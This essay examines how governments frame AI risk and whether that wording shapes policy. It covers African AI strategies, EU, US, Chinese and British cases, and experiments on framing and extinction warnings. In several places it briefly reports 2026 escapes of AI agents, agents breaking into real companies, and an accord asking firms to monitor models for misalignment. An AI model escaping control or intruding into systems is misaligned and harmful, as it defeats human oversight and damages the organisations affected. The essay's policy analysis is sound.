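The researchers built their categories partly from EU law, so the EU was always likely to score well. They also left out defence and national security, because governments often keep those rules unpublished and an outsider cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist. The results therefore do not cover military AI.

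In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) studied what African governments say about AI. They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten governments and the African Union, dating from 2023 to 2026. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union. The texts were too few and too varied for statistical methods, so they rated each one by hand on its tone and its attention to development and safety. They also rated how specific each strategy's plans were.

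The essay divides safety concerns into two types. "Proximate" risks come from existing systems and include disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. "Structural" risks include concentrated power, weaker human oversight and advanced systems whose goals conflict with people's. Loss of control belongs with these. Neither type covers CBRN weapons, so the essay has no finding on them.

Every strategy got a high rating for its emphasis on development. Iluobe and Selvan open with a remark by Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". Only Nigeria's and Morocco's strategies got a high rating for safety, while those of six countries got a low one. When governments did discuss safety, they mostly meant proximate risks and largely left out structural ones, although Kenya's strategy discusses the power of technology platforms.

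The ratings depend on the two researchers' judgement, and a strategy can promise more than a government will ever do. For example, Iluobe and Selvan rated South Africa's strategy as substantive, with medium attention to safety. But Schwab and colleagues found no relevant provision there, because the government had withdrawn its draft AI policy in April 2026 before adopting it.

### Is low attention a mistake?

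A government short of clinics and power stations could decide that AI safety is a luxury that has to wait until it has met more basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan consider this argument and quote a version of it from the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who said Africa "should not even talk about AI" while people lack electricity.

They accept that the argument has some merit but reply that many of the harms have already occurred. For example, altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions around Kenya's 2022 election. They also argue that large technology companies influence which problems governments treat as urgent, so governments do not weigh safety against growth in isolation.

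The first answer works for disinformation, which African governments already pay some attention to, but it does little to justify spending scarce staff time on loss of control. Iluobe and Selvan make a better case for that. They argue that other countries are writing the standards for advanced AI now, and that these will be hard to change later. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI testing bodies, and tests designed elsewhere don't reliably work for African languages and infrastructure. Joining that work would cost much less than regulating frontier models.

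Schwab and colleagues discuss a related case for restraint from the policy writer Anton Leicht, who argues that countries without frontier developers can do little to constrain those companies, and that their realistic task is to govern how people use the models. The government of Peru or Kenya, for example, cannot easily inspect a model before an American company releases it, and a detailed law on safe training might never apply to any developer it could enforce the law against.

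The expert ratings may also be the wrong standard for these countries, because 79 percent of the people Saeri and colleagues surveyed came from Europe or North America. A panel drawn mainly from Africa might have ranked the risks differently.

These are good reasons for such countries to write few rules about building models, but weaker reasons to ignore the consequences, since an engineered virus or an escaped AI agent could reach a country with no AI industry. Governments can prepare for both without any power over the developer, for instance by making DNA suppliers screen their orders and requiring banks and hospitals to report serious AI incidents. The same reasons don't excuse the gaps in American documents, because the United States hosts most of the leading developers.

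Incident reporting is well within what Leicht considers realistic work, yet ten of the twenty jurisdictions impose no duty of their own to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI. Canada has a public institute that evaluates AI, and the United Arab Emirates has a financial supervisor. Either body could receive such reports, but neither country requires anyone to send them.

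## Does the wording itself change which rules are made?

The wording probably does change which rules are made, but less than people who study framing tend to claim. In the American, British, European and Chinese cases, incidents best explain when governments acted, while the wording seems to have had more influence on which agency took charge and what kind of rule followed. This judgement rests on a handful of cases. Nobody has tested experimentally whether describing AI differently changes a law, and the existing experiments measure attention and opinion, such as whether a legislator's office clicks on a link.

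Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) go further in *The Stories We Govern By*, arguing that stories about AI narrow the range of policies governments consider. They compared a warning of extinction from MIRI, a manifesto for faster technological progress by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that studies AI's present harms. They looked at the future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, and how much choice people have. They conclude that people who fear extinction push for central control, that accelerationists like Andreessen reject regulation, and that some critics of present harms come to see reform as futile.

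They did not compare the texts with any laws, so the study shows what three sets of writers want but little about what governments do. Their findings also don't fully fit their argument. They say all three stories treat AI's path as fixed in advance, yet they find that DAIR expects people to reshape AI or refuse it. They also credit some critics with informing the EU's AI Act while calling those same critics fatalistic about reform.

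### Telling wording apart from its rivals

Official wording and rules can change at the same time because something else changed both. An incident can frighten officials into acting, companies can lobby for or against a rule, an agency can treat AI the way it treats everything else, or a party can win an election after promising a different policy. In these cases, the wording can seem to have caused the rule even though it didn't.

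The explanations predict different things. If wording matters by itself, rules should change after a new description catches on, even if events, officials and lobbyists stay the same. If incidents matter most, rules should change soon after an incident, even if the wording stays the same. If lobbying matters most, rules should move towards what the best-connected companies want, whatever words officials use. If agency mandates matter most, policy should survive a change of president but shift when another agency takes over. If party politics matters most, policy should shift with a change of president but survive a change of agency.

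| Case | The words | The rules | Main rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU rules for the most advanced models, 2023 | Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in September | Negotiators agreed the systemic-risk rules in December | ChatGPT's release in November 2022 |
| Change of US president, January 2025 | Many risks became one race | Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty on his first day | Party politics |
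| British institute, February 2025 | "Safety" became "security" | No new rules; the institute ruled out work on bias | Politics in Washington |
| US chip exports, 2022–2025 | A race with China throughout | Biden restricted exports; Trump's advisers favoured more of them | Different companies had access |
| Anthropic's export licence, June 2026 | Little change | A compulsory licence, withdrawn after 18 days | A reported flaw in the models' safeguards |
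| White House accord, September 2026 | Trump had just dismissed extinction | Voluntary controls and audits | Escapes of AI agents |
| "Super intelligence", September 2026 | A new official name | No change so far | None needed |
| China on loss of control, 2024–2026 | More explicit each year | Guidance, with a mandatory standard in draft | Incidents abroad |
| Pentagon reviews, 2026 | Delay became the main danger in January | Faster reviews of counter-drone weapons in September | The same secretary issued both |

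Chip exports are the hardest case for the view that wording drives policy, because two administrations used the same words to justify nearly opposite rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Biden's officials, some of whom expected AGI soon, tried to keep advanced chips from China so that America would reach it first. Trump's advisers mostly doubted that AGI was close and thought America would win if the whole world ran on American technology. David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own.

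Entman's definition counts the proposed remedy as part of a frame. By that definition, the two administrations had different frames, because they disagreed about what winning meant. But if every difference in policy counts as a difference in framing, no case could ever show that framing had no effect on policy.

Events in the summer of 2026 support the incident explanation. Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about extinction, and 19 days later he signed an accord asking companies to monitor their models for signs of misalignment. His description of the danger had hardly changed, but AI agents had broken into real companies in the meantime.

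Incidents explain the timing of a rule better than its contents. The June 2026 order on hacking came after Claude Mythos Preview, which seems to explain its timing, but its contents seem to have other causes. The order gave the testing to the National Security Agency because officials saw the problem as one of hacking, and the review period shrank after technology executives and investors complained to Trump.

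Lobbying is also hard to separate from wording because lobbyists choose words for their effect. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. The same article reports that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and said OpenAI could keep up only with billions of dollars of public money. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. (Transformer's main funder also paid for fellowships that placed AI specialists in Biden's government, as the article discloses.)

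The revocation of Biden's order looks like party politics. The Republican platform had promised it in July 2024, six months before Trump took office and a year before his Action Plan. But in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) found that wording and party can work together. They surveyed 129 state legislators' offices in late 2021 and early 2022, and traced debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Members of both parties often cooperated then, partly because nobody had settled what kind of problem AI was.

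Sponsors used that freedom for what Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping", attaching a bill to whichever policy area has the easiest politics. For example, a sponsor could present a bill on insurance algorithms as being about fair prices or racial justice, and the racial justice description would be more likely to split the parties. Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to issues already associated with one party. This is decent evidence that a description can help a bill pass, but only about 2 percent of the offices invited took the survey, and the case studies cover only laws that passed, so they can't show whether a different description would have saved a bill that failed.

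New wording sometimes leaves policy mostly unchanged. *Looking through a policy window* found that advocates of AI ethics had remarkable success in getting their concerns into American policy documents, but that officials added this language to a traditional strategy of promoting innovation. China's frameworks on loss of control have also mostly changed the wording so far, though the draft standard on agents could turn their language into duties.

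Hegseth's Pentagon comes closest to the sequence that framing theory would predict, in which new wording leads to new rules. His January strategy named delay as the main danger, and his September memorandum sped up reviews of counter-drone weapons. But Hegseth wanted faster adoption all along, so the strategy may have announced a decision he had already made. In that case, different wording would have led to the same memorandum.

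### What the experiments measured

The best experiment on legislators is by Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office got one of six messages at random. Each message contained a story, expert information, or just background on the think tank, and framed AI as either technological competition or an ethical issue. One story was about the rivalry between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

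Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent relative to the background email, and stories raised it by 34 percent. If 100 offices would have responded to the background email, about 134 would have responded to a story. Framing AI as a matter of competition with China rather than ethics made no detectable difference to engagement, and Schiff and Schiff (2024) report in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that this held for both parties.

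"Engagement" meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. The experiment therefore shows that a story gets a busy office to look at AI, but it didn't measure what the legislator then supports. Attention may not lead to support, since *When Tried and True Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021) found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for public spending on childcare. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT, when few legislators had firm views on AI that could compete with an email's message.

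Adam Zelizer used a stronger design in a study he describes in Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He worked for a caucus in a southern state legislature and prepared briefings on 16 real bills. For each of about 75 legislators, he picked four bills at random, held the briefings, and compared how legislators treated the bills he had briefed them on with how they treated the others. He was testing the effect of information, not wording, but a researcher could adapt the method by briefing some legislators on an AI testing bill as a safety measure and others on the same bill as a defence against China, giving both groups the same facts, and then recording who co-sponsored it or voted for it.

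#### Race language and public opinion

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a survey experiment that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019. Some respondents read that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. One version of the warning quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Everyone then said whether America should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant losing some of its advantages.

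Only the warning with Musk's quotation clearly changed minds, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The text on staying ahead of China had little effect, but every respondent, including the control group, had already read that "an AI arms race is beginning". Zhang and Dafoe's experiment therefore compared different reactions to a race and can't show what happens when people first hear about one. Respondents also saw less conflict between the two policies than Washington does, with a correlation of only −0.05 between their two answers.

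A poll from America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found a larger effect in the other direction. The share of respondents who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, though only to 33 percent, after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The poll apparently had no control group, so some of the change could come from answering the same question twice.

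Seeing AI as a race does not seem to make people oppose rules. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10, and 37 percent gave it a 10. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026, a majority of voters chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Views on the race also differ by party. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead in AI.

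The alternatives offered in a poll can matter as much as the description. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 63 percent of likely voters preferred banning more powerful AI to having no regulation, but only 21 percent chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Both AIPI, which campaigns for AI regulation, and its opponents could truthfully quote either figure.

#### Do politicians follow the public's framing?

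Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tried to find out by comparing about 4.9 million Twitter posts on AI by members of the public from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from Congress. Software sorted the posts by whether they treated AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or international competition. Schiff then used vector autoregression, a method that tests whether one series helps to predict another. In simplified form, the equation for Congress is

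Cₜ = a + Σ bₖ Cₜ₋ₖ + Σ dₖ Pₜ₋ₖ + eₜ

where Cₜ is the number of congressional posts in period t, P is the number of public posts, k counts periods back in time, and e is whatever the equation fails to predict. The public "leads" Congress if its earlier posts improve the prediction, which means that the d terms differ from zero.

Public attention to AI predicted later attention in Congress for posts about AI in general or its economic side, but not for posts about ethics or competition with China. Schiff warns that the method offers only limited evidence of causation, since a news story could reach the public first and politicians later. The data are also thin, because Congress produced only 187 posts about competition in three years. Still, the result does not support the idea that members of Congress talked about a race because their constituents did.

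### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Critics say extinction warnings draw attention away from harms that have already happened, such as discrimination and deepfakes. *Nature*'s editors made this argument in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes it most sharply in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making.

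Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives exaggerate future dangers, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only their companies can control what they have built. Kayser-Bril considers this a better method than that of the tobacco companies, which defended cigarettes in the 1950s by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril notes that the European Commission's 2021 documents did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. By September 2023, von der Leyen was quoting the extinction statement, and moments later she praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, according to the article, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

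The last step is the weakest, because the Commission did not formally propose delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses until November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and its main arguments were competitiveness and simpler rules. American companies that fought regulation also talked mostly about China, since they had little reason to tell legislators that their products might kill everyone. Transformer reports that Andreessen's firm funded a website telling Californians that a safety-testing bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

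Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), at Germany's Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of tipping points, and frequent comparisons of AI with human minds. Few of the papers considered who owns the infrastructure or how much power large technology companies have. They argue that this kind of speculation harms the regulation of present problems and creates "political lock-in effects". As evidence they cite von der Leyen's speech, Yoshua Bengio's role in drafting the EU's code of practice, and the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

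The review by Bareis and colleagues is useful on the quality of the academic literature, but it did not study how legislators spent their time. One of its political examples is also evidence against its argument. It says that JD Vance's ties to Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy. But in Paris, Vance spoke about AI opportunity and warned against too much regulation, and Andreessen campaigned against a bill aimed at catastrophic risk.

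#### A test with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives draw the public's attention away from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single style so that only their subject would differ between groups.

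Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely it is within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how existential headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. P is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the adjustment, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance.

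| What people rated | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (P below 0.01) | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |

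Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it, by about 7 percent of the scale's range, but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. Only one result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, a drop of 0.42. That drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and disappeared in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

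This is good evidence against a distraction effect on the public, at least from one short reading. It is much weaker evidence about legislators, because a participant can rate both dangers a nine, while a committee with ten hearing days must take a day from one subject to give it to another. Legislators also hear the same warnings for years from people who want something, and they depend on staff and witnesses whose interests can shift the agenda even if legislators' own worries stay the same.

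Evidence on what governments did is mixed. Two weeks after Newsom signed California's law on catastrophic risk in 2025, he signed another on companion chatbots, partly to protect children. The EU's negotiators added rules for the most advanced models to an Act that already covered discrimination in hiring and welfare. Schwab and colleagues counted 21 provisions on assessing risks to fundamental rights and 11 on loss of control. None of this looks like catastrophic risks crowding out present harms, though nobody knows how many rules on present harms these governments would have written otherwise.

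The clearest case for the critics' side comes from Britain. When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute in 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so a public body with a fixed staff did choose some dangers over others. But they justified this in terms of security and crime, and said little about extinction.

Some campaigners worry that extinction warnings don't move people enough. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children were the most effective themes and that existential risk was the least effective in every demographic group. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They propose campaigning on everyday harms and using the resulting pressure to get rules on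 the largest risks too.

The plan could fail, because voters who are worried about children and chatbots may be satisfied with a law that covers only that. The researchers also work for campaigning and advocacy organisations, and they ran the test before the escapes of 2026 gave people real incidents to think about. But their findings fit those of Hoes and Gilardi. If warning of extinction is a poor way to rouse the public, scientists and executives with access to leaders probably did more than voters to get it into the Bletchley Declaration and von der Leyen's speech.

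### Is security language worth its costs?

Security language can get a reluctant government to act. Officials worried about foreign users imposed a compulsory licence on Anthropic, while the computer scientists who warned about the technology itself got a voluntary accord. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who generally prefer the language of risk management, concede that a government can mobilise its own security agencies more easily than it can start a multilateral effort. National measures could therefore lead to international ones. They also think that a compulsory, government-monitored register of all AI systems above a certain capability would probably need security framing first, because it goes well beyond what legislators accept in ordinary politics.

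The licence also shows the drawbacks, since no other agency reviewed it and it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Security language can justify speeding up AI development as easily as slowing it down. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI faster. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Wæver's warning that states may use security claims to expand their power without good reason.

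Under risk management, as they describe it, officials would accept that some dangers can't be removed entirely, plan for the long term instead of declaring emergencies, and weigh security alongside social and economic aims. This suits a danger such as a model that gradually gets better at biology much more than a sudden leak of a model's weights, when officials would have only hours to respond and might need powers they do not normally have.

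#### Cooperation between rivals

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* blames the framing of AI as a race for weak international agreements as well as weak domestic rules. It argues that a government that sees every limit as a handicap will sign only statements of principle. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules.

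There is some direct evidence that the race language does damage. In July 2025 the White House opened its Action Plan by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the plan was published, and Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The race framing may also be partly wrong about China. The country's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI, and its planners compare AI to electricity more readily than to a bomb.

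China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that the two governments were not coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement, but that researchers kept working together. In March 2026, specialists from both countries met at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare their countries' rules for frontier AI. Trump and Xi have since agreed to a dialogue and an emergency channel, although both governments still talk about rivalry. Race language evidently makes cooperation harder but not impossible. Much of the difficulty would remain whatever wording the governments used, because the two countries do compete for chips, markets and military advantage.

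#### Accepting security language and limiting it

Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks the debate over whether to treat AI as a security matter is nearly over, because states have always taken control of technologies that threatened their monopoly on force, and frontier AI now threatens it. Leicht expects officials to ask whether someone could remove an open model's safeguards, get round the limits on a paid one or steal its weights. Companies can honestly answer only that this is unlikely or would take some time. Leicht expects intelligence officials to reject such answers, and incidents to keep giving politicians a reason to side with those officials.

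Governments failed to restrict encryption in the 1990s because anyone could copy the software. Leicht argues that AI is easier to control, since it depends on large data centres, scarce chips, and investors who need the government's goodwill. A government could also use its own advanced AI to watch for competitors, which would make its control hard to undo. Leicht advises accepting that security agencies will be involved and dividing power over AI between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside bodies.

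The prediction fits the summer of 2026 well, but "inevitable" is too strong, because industry can still slow the process down. The same administration withdrew its export licence within weeks, weakened its testing proposal after a few phone calls, and left most of the September accord to the companies. Leicht's account of what officials will tolerate is a more serious problem for Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, because "unlikely, and we are monitoring it" is the language of risk management. If security officials reject that answer from companies, they may also reject it from a civilian regulator.

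Washington has mostly concentrated the power to judge AI's dangers in the president's agencies. The National Security Agency's benchmark is secret, an intelligence chief leads the Super Intelligence Force, and the civilian testing centre has stopped publishing. Two proposals in Congress would spread this power more widely. The FRONTIER Act would license outside verifiers, and the proposal for a scale of hazard levels would place independent examiners inside the leading companies. Those examiners would deal only with national security, so legislators could fully adopt the security framing without making the president's agencies the only judges of what is dangerous.
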